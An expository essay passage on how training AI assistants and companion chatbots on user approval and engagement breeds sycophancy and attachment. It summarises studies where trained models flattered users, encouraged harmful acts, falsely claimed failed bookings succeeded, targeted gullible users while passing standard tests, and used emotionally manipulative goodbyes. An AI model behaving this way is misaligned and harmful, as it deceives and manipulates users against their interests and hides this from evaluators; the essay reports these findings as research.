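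A platform could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained for long-run engagement, one trained for the next click, or a plain chronological feed. After a year, it would give all three groups the same varied recommendations for a few months. If the long-run group's choices were more uniform and easier to predict than the other groups', and stayed that way, that would strongly support Russell's argument. A year may be too short, since Americans who moved kept some of their old grocery habits for decades. Outside researchers can't easily run this test because they don't control what a company trains its algorithm to maximise.

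## AI assistants trained on users' approval

A recommender chooses among existing items, whereas an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a new answer for each user. Training can therefore affect everything about the answer, including its facts, its tone and how readily it agrees with the user. Companies train assistants partly on people's approval, which is a measure of satisfaction, like clicks or sales. An assistant can earn approval by being right, but also through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

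### How ratings become behaviour

A company first trains a language model to predict a huge amount of text. The resulting model writes fluently but is not yet a useful assistant, so the company trains it further. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method that relies on human feedback.

First, users or paid raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The company uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict what people will approve of. It gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually

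1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer over another is 50% when their scores are equal and 73% when it scores one point higher. The assistant then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the company can repeat this step far more often than it could ask people to rate them.

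This process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that 55% of the time, people choose an answer that agrees with them over an equally good one that doesn't. The reward model will learn to give agreement a bonus of 0.2 points. An assistant trained hard to score highly will then agree whenever doing so doesn't lose it points elsewhere, which may be far more than 55% of the time.

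Companies can also train assistants on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that this feedback is free and that satisfying users suits a company's commercial interests. It also gives the assistant more to exploit, because users often describe themselves in the conversation. An assistant trained on their ratings can therefore learn to treat different people differently, whereas an assistant trained on paid raters' judgments usually knows nothing about the rater and can only learn what pleases raters on average.

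### Why flattery can be cheaper than a correct answer

An assistant can often tell a user's opinion from the question, even when the correct answer is hard to find. Suppose users ask difficult questions on which their view is wrong. They approve of 80% of correct answers, 60% of answers that agree with them, and 20% of answers that are wrong in some other way. If the assistant finds the correct answer 40% of the time when it tries, trying gets approval 44% of the time (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%), while agreeing gets it 60% of the time. Trying would get more approval than agreeing only if the assistant were right more than two-thirds of the time.

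More capable models should pass that threshold on many questions, especially in programming, where users can run the code and see whether it works. Ability helps less with personal advice. If a user gives a thumbs-up only half the time when told he has treated his sister badly, agreeing with him still earns more approval, even if the assistant's judgment is always right.

Flattery resembles the cheap good B in the two-goods example, except that the supplier may not have to pay for persuasion, because most people already enjoy hearing that they are right. An assistant can exploit this taste without changing it. It may also give a user a false belief, for instance that a bad business plan is sound, so that he chooses badly by his own standards. His tastes would have changed if he came to value candid advice less and preferred the flattering answer even when he knew it was flattery.

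Training on approval could reward an assistant for changing what users value, because people rate an answer after they have read it. Carroll and colleagues argue that many common ways of training on human feedback come close to rewarding a system for influencing the people who judge it. Their argument covers anything that affects a person's judgment, including beliefs and passing emotions. For example, an assistant that cheers someone up may get a better rating without changing what that person values.

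### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what an assistant learns when it is trained only to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users in four kinds of conversation. In each round, the simulated users rated the assistant's answers, and training then reinforced the behavior they liked and discouraged the behavior they disliked.

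| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | Claim that the booking had gone through, or steer the user away from making one |
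| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good experience they had if they went ahead | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The researchers had partly built this in by deciding what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge, for example, that it is unrealistic for every user who tries something harmful to have a good time. But the assistant still had to learn how to please these users, and the methods it learned went against its earlier safety training.

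In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, most users rewarded good advice and only a few rewarded encouragement. The background information portrayed those few as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the background information did not state that these users were gullible.

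Even a small group of users who prefer encouragement to sound advice can change what an assistant trained on approval learns to do. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. An assistant that has to treat all users alike will give sound advice, because that earns 98 approvals and encouragement earns two. If it can tell the users apart, it can earn all 100 by giving each user what they approve of. Likewise, in a market, the majority's good judgment protects the minority only if everyone has to buy the same product.

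Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples from public safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, screening stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, screening removed much of the harmful material, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

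Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected no change after training. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding the safety data improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully in therapy conversations.

The experiment is mainly about exploiting existing tastes, because the researchers fixed in advance how each simulated user would rate answers. The assistant could learn to find susceptible users but could not make users susceptible. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

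Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. These are still old and fairly small models, and the users were simulated. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions.

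### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

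The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The two posts differ slightly on how new the practice was. The first presents such ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes the signal as an addition.

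A company that combines several signals has to decide how to weight them, and a small change in the weights can reverse the result. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 30%, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If approval has a weight of 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

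OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in a small trial that tracked thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. A model that training has made better at pleasing users will do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

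In comments quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something did go wrong. Both views can be right, because a complaint about a wrong date can point to an error, but users may also approve of a response just because it agrees with their theory.

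Afterward, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials look good. It also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The flattery was obvious enough to cause a public backlash, which suggests that many users did not want so much of it. Milder flattery might have won approval without the complaints.

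### Flattering advice and real quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide, including coverage of a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and individual tragedies reveal little about the average user. The researchers therefore tested how flattering advice affects people in general.

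Eleven AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

That second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to give only a verdict on these posts, according to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and a coin toss would also have cleared about half the posters. Establishing a bias toward the user would require knowing how often the models blame people whom the readers had cleared. The comparison on ordinary requests for advice is more persuasive because the human advisers could also approve or disapprove, and they approved much less often. The researchers ran these tests between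 March and August 2025 on models that included GPT-5, so newer models may do better or worse.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o. One was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

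| After discussing their own conflict | Flattering version compared with critical version |
| --- | --- |
| How far they believed they were in the right | 25% higher |
| How willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | 10% lower |
| How highly they rated the answers | 9% higher |
| How likely they were to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |

The effects on people's judgment were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single answer. In the two such experiments, flattery raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 62% and 43%, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, about half of the participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

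These experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people too apologetic. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral answers but found that people often read them as approval. They chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live conversations, so nobody can say which group judged more accurately who was at fault. The imagined quarrels are clearer, since the forum's readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. All the measures come from the same session, and people who feel unwilling to apologise then may do so a week later.

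Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and the preprint reports that those who talked to the critical chatbot used these words about as often. The flattering chatbot's users seem to have approved of it because they thought it was a good, impartial adviser. If so, their ratings reflect an existing taste for impartial advice and a mistaken belief that they were getting it. In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, people who knew the answer came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a person had written it, but the flattery influenced their judgment just as much.

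### What users of Claude rated highly

Laboratory participants may behave differently from people who turn to an assistant with their own problems. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. More than 95% of the classifications were within one step of a human judge's on a four-step severity scale.

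Researchers looked for conversations in which the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed it moral judgments or important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

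In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users sent with few or no changes. When it distorted people's beliefs, it usually validated what they already thought and rarely invented anything. The users typically asked for this validation and then built on it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and for those in which users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, partly because the signs of this often included regret. For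 instance, some users sent messages that Claude had written and then said the words did not sound like them. A company can learn about harm from a rating only if the user has noticed the harm before rating the conversation.

People who rate conversations are not typical users, and someone in distress may be grateful for any reply. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. The researchers could not observe how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer, but Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison in their experiments and also found that people preferred the flattering answer.

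Potentially harmful conversations became more common among those users rated over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Possible causes include newer models, a change in who left ratings, and users' growing readiness to confide in Claude.

### Whether companies can train it out

Companies can train a reward model to score honesty as well as approval, and they increasingly train on examples generated from a written statement of how the assistant should behave. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

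Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 possible replies to each. They then selected the reply that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large groups of these replies. The share of harmful replies hardly changed as the groups grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model scored highly the kinds of replies that Claude's users appear to prefer.

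This partly supports the developers' case. The reward model did not amplify the problem as raw approval might, but it did not correct it either, although better replies were sometimes available. Sharma and colleagues suggest training reward models to consider whether an answer supports the user's own judgment. This would require a program that reliably recognises such answers, and the one they used was inconsistent. It sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

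Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback and how much the model learns earlier, from text written by people who flatter one another. If much of it comes from that text, removing thumbs-up ratings from training will not be enough, and companies will have to train against it.

Companies now test new models before release and publish many of the results in system cards. Sharma and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. A good score on a general sycophancy test shows that the model avoids flattering users in the situations tested. It is weaker evidence that the model treats every kind of user well, since the standard tests missed the targeted behaviour in the simulated therapy conversations. A company can look for such behaviour by examining conversations like those it trained the model on, but outsiders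 usually don't have access to them.

### Whether users' tastes change

Most of this evidence shows assistants exploiting tastes that people already had. People liked to hear that they were right long before language models existed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation changed participants' beliefs about who was at fault rather than their values.

In the study of Claude, the category closest to a taste change is users handing their moral judgments to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case among the 1.5 million conversations of a user coming to make judgments at odds with their own values. But their method depended on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really changed would probably feel no regret and might well give a thumbs-up.

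Two other studies come closer to measuring people's tastes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which people used an assigned chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. If talking to friends becomes less satisfying even though the friends haven't changed, the person may have started to want something different from a conversation. Alternatively, talking to friends might seem less satisfying only by comparison with the chatbot, and the effect might fade once people stop using it.

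*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even when they had not chosen the AI the first time and its support was no better for them. The shift therefore seems unlikely to come from learning that the AI was more helpful. However, participants made their next choice immediately after the conversation, so the preference may not have lasted. To test for a lasting change, the researchers designed a further study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day for a month. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

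Even a lasting change in users' tastes would not show that training had favoured it. The ratings that companies describe using mostly come soon after an answer so, like a recommender's reward for the next click, they do not reward changes in taste that take weeks to form. For now, any such change is more likely to be a side effect of flattery than a result that training selected for. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would penalise flattery that users come to regret, but, as with recommenders, a longer horizon could also reward changing users' tastes.

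## Companion chatbots: attachment as the thing supplied

Companion chatbots such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer attachment as the product, whereas users of a general assistant may grow attached to it while getting help with something else. Companion chatbots talk like a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that such apps have hundreds of millions of users and earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising.

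Each reply costs little to generate, so a company's profit depends heavily on how long customers stay. If a subscription costs $10 a month and 20% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for five months and pays $50. If only 15% cancel, the average rises to 6.7 months and $67. Longer conversations raise computing costs without raising subscription revenue, but an app that shows advertisements earns more from them.

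People also look for company outside companion apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

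*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind Chai selected its chatbot's replies for engagement. Paid raters are expensive and find it hard to judge what is engaging, so the researchers used signals that users give anyway, such as whether they sent another message or pressed a button to get a different reply.

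They trained a reward model on millions of these signals, much as other companies train one on ratings. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot, a small language model further trained on novels, stayed the same. The researchers then gave separate groups of new users different reward models for 30 days and compared these groups with one that had no reward model.

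| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 of every 100 new users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, about 13 would still be active with the best one. The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so a company funded by subscriptions and one funded by advertising might choose different models.

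Star ratings were much less useful. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

Irvine and colleagues assume that users talk longer and come back because they find the replies captivating. The fall in requests for a different reply suggests that the replies improved. But the researchers did not ask users whether they were glad to have spent the time, so some of the extra use could come from habit or a self-control problem.

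The reward model accounted for only the next message or two, but the researchers compared versions by how many users were still active after 30 days. As with slot machines, a company that keeps whatever performs best can select for attachment without intending to.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as it did for Mollie, who played slot machines more compulsively after winning had stopped exciting her. A company that counts return visits measures something closer to wanting than to liking.

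Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship can separate the two. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

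They randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to these versions for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. Some participants discussed personal and emotional subjects, and others discussed British politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm versions minus cold ones | What happened to the gap over the month |
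| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | Little change |
| How connected and understood they felt | +10.3 | Shrank |
| How sad they were when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Whether they would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the end, allowing for earlier answers |

The warm versions became less engaging over time, while participants grew to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, but faster with the warm versions.

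The wish for future AI companionship is closer to a change in taste than anything in the studies of flattery. One conversation with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on that wish a month later, and people who talked to one for a month found that its appeal faded. Both results count against the alternative explanation, that participants had simply gained information by learning that they enjoyed talking to a warm chatbot.

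The evidence that wanting separated from liking is weaker than the table may suggest. Even at the end, participants found the warm versions slightly more engaging than the cold ones, so it is unsurprising that they also wanted more of them. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but those with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with cold ones.

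Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's answers over the month and found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants. They calculate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. Their figures imply that it appeared in about 25% of people with a warm version and 21% with a cold one, so most of those who showed it would probably have done so without the warmth. Combining a warm chatbot with emotional conversations had a larger effect, adding one person in every 11.

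The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but small average effects. People who talked about their emotions ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. Comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations did some good, not that the emotional ones did harm, but the researchers had not assigned people to those two groups at random.

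Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the warmest version. The warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior. The typical 2025 model was at about 0.3 on the same scale.

These results suggest that a company's choice of satisfaction measure matters as much as how long it waits to measure. After a first conversation, people rate warm chatbots much higher than less warm ones. The gap is much smaller after a month, so training on those later ratings would partly correct the bias towards warmth. Training on return visits after a month might not correct it, because people can keep wanting an AI's company after some of the pleasure has faded.

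### What the apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps can also try to keep users from ending a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to this farewell used some form of emotional manipulation, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

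In three sets of real conversations, from Flourish and two other chatbots, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, they get a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

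| The chatbot's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| It complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
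| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Anger at the chatbot's replies also led people to write more, though few were openly hostile. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, 43% answered politely, and 15% reacted negatively.

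Customers can punish a company for a clinging or threatening chatbot by leaving. But the most effective tactic kept people six times as long as a neutral goodbye, with no sign that it made them more inclined to quit. A company that tested replies by both engagement and cancellations would therefore drop the clinging and threatening replies and keep using the most effective tactic.

The amounts of time were small, and participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needed to be elsewhere. We also can't tell from the audit whether the companies designed these replies. A model trained on novels and role-play may have learned to imitate clingy lovers, and a company that measures only engagement has little reason to remove that behavior.

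### Loneliness in longer trials

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four OpenAI researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the trial. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss a particular kind of subject.

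On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after accounting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month is going badly may use a chatbot more.

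The results for the engaging voice fit less easily with a simple account of addictive design. People who used it talked to the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed, yet they were less dependent on it than people who typed for the same length of time. This comparison may understate the voice's harm because it leaves out any harm caused by the longer use.

Other trials have included people who did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day with either a companion chatbot or word games. After 21 days, they found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in relationships with family and friends. Chatbot users reported a growing desire to connect with other people during the first two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper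 Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later.

In a trial described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI designed to be an ideal friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. However, a fellow student can become a friend on campus, an advantage over the chatbot that has little to do with the quality of the conversation.

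Observational studies have followed people for longer. 404 Media describes one that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with an AI to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. Lonely people are also more likely to want a companion, which could explain some of these findings, and following people over time only partly rules that out.

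### Relief, and relationships on their own terms

Companion chatbots seem to make people feel better for a while. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to a companion eased loneliness because people felt heard. *CoMPASS* (2026), which otherwise criticizes chatbots for encouraging dependence, cites a study in which the relief was similar to that from human contact. Freeland Fisher reports in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* that chatting with the AI also generally felt good at the time to students in the trial, but had not reduced their loneliness after two weeks.

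Temporary relief can still be worth paying for. A hot bath, for example, eases back pain without curing it. But the relief is less worthwhile if it replaces something with a more lasting benefit, such as an evening with friends, and results from the trials conflict on whether companion chatbots do this.

A defender of companion apps can also object to judging them by their effect on loneliness. An adult who enjoys a nightly conversation with a fictional character may value it as others value novels, without expecting it to replace anyone. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, found that the same systems intensified the feelings users already had, with good results for some and bad ones for others. A trial could therefore find no average effect even if the apps helped some users and harmed others.

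The psychologist Nicholas Epley takes the opposite view. He told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot can't give people the sense of being known by another person, and so creates no meaningful connection. The objection is strong if the user wants to be known, but weaker for someone who knows the companion is software and wants only the conversation.

Respect for an adult's own terms does not justify everything the apps do. Someone who has decided to log off has stated their terms, and a chatbot that claims to need them is using a falsehood to override that decision. Attachment that grows over months is harder to judge, because the app partly shapes the user's later approval. It would help to know whether people choose the companion again after a few weeks without it, when the habit has had time to weaken.

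### Laws aimed at companions

New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to users of all ages. *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours during a long one. The companion must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Mondaq reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day but users cannot sue under the law.

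California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to notify users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Companies must report each year on their crisis referrals from July 2027, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

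An earlier draft of the bill targeted the incentive itself. According to a California Assembly committee's summary, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging more use. Trade groups opposed the bill, and the enacted version omits this rule.

The notices probably do little about attachment. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and most did not believe that AI was conscious, but they still grew attached. Their conversations lasted ten minutes or less, so a reminder after three hours would never have appeared.

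In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the default settings for children limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. They also switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for memory from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, companies must either establish every user's age or treat everyone as a child, and must also assess risks and pay for independent safety audits. A related law places a four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16.

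Switching off notifications removes an easy way to bring a child back. The case for switching off memory is weaker, at least on the evidence from adults, because giving the chatbot access to past conversations mostly made no difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The time limits would not have affected any participant in either four-week trial, but they would affect a child who talks to a companion all evening.

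Both California laws cover chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) warns that the line between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear. Where courts draw that line matters a great deal, because so many people who want company from an AI get it from a general assistant.

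In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Their answers could show outsiders which satisfaction measures the companies use. The FTC has so far set no rules for companion chatbots.

China's rules on human-like AI services address the design more directly. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave, and barred companies from making dependence a design goal. The ban on obstructing exits is fairly easy to check, since an inspector can repeatedly say goodbye to the chatbot and read its replies. It is harder to prove that a company made dependence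 a goal, because it can create dependence while aiming only for conversations that people return to.

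## Whether the restraints on firms also restrain AI systems

A firm that would profit from changing its customers' tastes still faces limits. Rivals offer other products, persuasion costs money, customers can leave, a bad reputation drives buyers away, and the law forbids some methods. Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if producers could determine what people want, and these limits are much of the reason to think producers can't. But most of the evidence for these limits comes from companies that sell things like soap and cigarettes, not from systems that hold a separate conversation with every customer.

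### Rival sellers

In the example of goods A and B, a single supplier sold both. A is worth 10 to the customer and costs 6 to make. B is worth 3 and costs 1, and spending 2 on persuasion makes the customer value it at 8. Suppose rivals sell A at its cost of 6. The customer gains 4 by buying A, so he will buy B instead only if he gains at least 4 from it. Before persuasion he would turn B down even if it were free. Afterwards he will pay up to 4 for it, and a firm that is the only seller of B earns 4 − 1 − 2 = 1.

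| | Price of B | Persuader's profit | Customer's gain, by resulting tastes | Customer's gain, by original tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No persuasion, customer buys A for 6 | – | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Persuasion, one firm sells B | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Persuasion, rivals copy B | 1 | −2 | 7 | 2 |

Rivals who sell A save the customer money. Without them he paid 8 for B and, by his original tastes, lost 5 instead of 1. But they don't reduce the seller's incentive to persuade him. With or without them, the switch to B brings the seller 3 before the cost of persuasion, so persuasion is profitable whenever it costs less than 3.

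If rivals can copy B, they push its price down to 1, and the firm that did the persuading loses the 2 it spent. Competition therefore discourages a firm from creating a want that others can serve, but does much less to discourage wants tied to one supplier. Even a short head start over rivals may make persuasion worthwhile, since a single sale at 4 covers its cost.

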